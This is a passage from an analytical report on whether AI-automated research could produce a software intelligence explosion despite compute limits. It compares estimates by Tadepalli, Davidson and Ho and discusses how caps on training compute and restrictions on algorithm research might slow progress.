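At first, a company could run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will take no more compute to run than current ones. It also includes compute that the company might want for experiments or customers.

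For progress to keep accelerating, this workforce has to keep growing on the same hardware. Tadepalli says this requires both greater capability, which lets AI systems do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency, which lets the same compute do more work on each task. If only capability improves, the company spreads a constant supply of AI labour over more tasks, while efficiency gains alone leave some tasks that still need humans, and these delay the rest.

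Growth accelerates only if the returns for both capability and efficiency are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy data from before AI did much of the research. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

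By design, the model excludes limits on experiments and training. The 49% is therefore optimistic in one respect, because the three uses of compute affect one another. For example, overtraining reduces the compute needed to run a model but increases the compute needed to train it, so a limit on training runs could also slow the growth of the AI workforce.

The returns to more AI labour may also diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

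### How soon the limits would matter

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably matter only in the late stages. The table uses the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights on labour and compute. It gives the speed of software progress relative to today if labour grows while compute stays constant:

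| Increase in research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would limit progress to less than six times today's speed. Davidson considers a limit below ten times today's speed implausible for AI research and expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. Studies of manufacturing mostly measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. They could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or switch to methods that need less compute.

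The table doesn't account for improvements becoming harder to find, and this growing difficulty is a problem for Davidson's view even when σ is 1. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 41%. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, progress would then keep accelerating only if the returns to research exceeded 2. Most of the central estimates cited here are below 2.

Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that size, yet measured progress didn't slow. Scale dependence is a good objection to this argument, because old inventions could have become more valuable as training runs grew, keeping measured progress steady even if researchers were making fewer new discoveries.

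In 2025, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) added the limit on final training runs. It suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. In the first table, halving r increases the time for ten doublings from 17 months to 136.

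Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but doesn't rule it out. He thinks earlier analyses made two errors with opposite effects. They assumed that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, while his best guess is 10, and they ignored the contribution of growing training runs. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 3 to 10 slightly more than doubles r, which would roughly cancel out halving r to account for constant compute. But the higher rate is very uncertain, and it includes improvements in data and post-training, where the effect of scale is even less clear.

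Ho doubts that researchers could easily find large gains that don't need more training compute, because they would probably have found them already. The best reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies have had little reason to look. This reply is weaker for academics, who have worked with small budgets for years. But a company might run far more AI systems as researchers than there are academics.

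Ho acknowledges that better data might offer another way around the limit. AI systems could build new training tasks without a larger final training run. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that building these tasks will get harder once models surpass human experts, because the models could no longer learn from better human examples. It predicts slower progress at each step but still expects progress to accelerate.

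Ho and Davidson disagree less than their arguments suggest. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, which is inside Davidson's range.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Tillman discusses, recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOPs. It notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, which would gradually weaken the cap. It therefore proposes restricting research on algorithms as well, a measure it describes as controversial.

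If efficiency improves more slowly at a constant budget, the cap would hold for longer. The table shows how long it would take for a model that now needs 10^26 FLOPs to fit under a cap of 10^24:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's experiments at 10^19 FLOPs | 10 |
| 1.73 | Half the usual trend, on a logarithmic scale | 8 |
| 2 to 5 | Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b | 3 to 7 |
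| 3 | The usual trend | 4 |

The first two rows support Tillman's view that a cap could last about twice as long as the usual trend implies. The comparison with GPT-3 gives less reason for confidence, because both of its models used a budget much closer to the cap and its range includes the usual rate. However, the newer model may have benefited from text written by larger models, and developers could no longer train such models under a cap.

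The papers from Barnett's catalogue discussed earlier each used at most 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs across all their experiments. A cap of 10^24 FLOPs on individual training runs would therefore have allowed all of that work, though it might have prevented large confirmation tests that companies didn't publish.

The cap would therefore reduce the value of scale-dependent discoveries more than it would prevent them. Preventing them would require limiting the total compute available for research. Even a total equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of Barnett's innovations, but few of the recent ones that change the model or its training, at least with the experiments their inventors ran. A government relying on a cap would still have to track efficiency and might need to lower the cap over time, but slower efficiency gains would give it more time to do so.

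### Restricting algorithms while compute grows

As Tillman describes *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, the largest training runs would instead grow from 10^26 FLOPs now to 10^32 in 2035, while governments tried to slow progress in algorithms.

Tillman expects research progress to be difficult once training compute stops growing if many future gains depend on scale, because such gains are easier to notice in larger runs. Larger runs might also reveal methods that nobody had thought to restrict.

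Barnett's figures suggest that eight H100s would need less than four hours to perform as much computation as all the experiments in the original Transformer paper. If the next important idea proves useful at a similar scale, a government would have to monitor a very large number of small computers to stop people from finding it.

Restrictions would work best on methods that help only in very large runs, because few organisations could test them and inspectors could supervise what those organisations train. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because researchers rarely try an idea in a large run after it fails in small ones.
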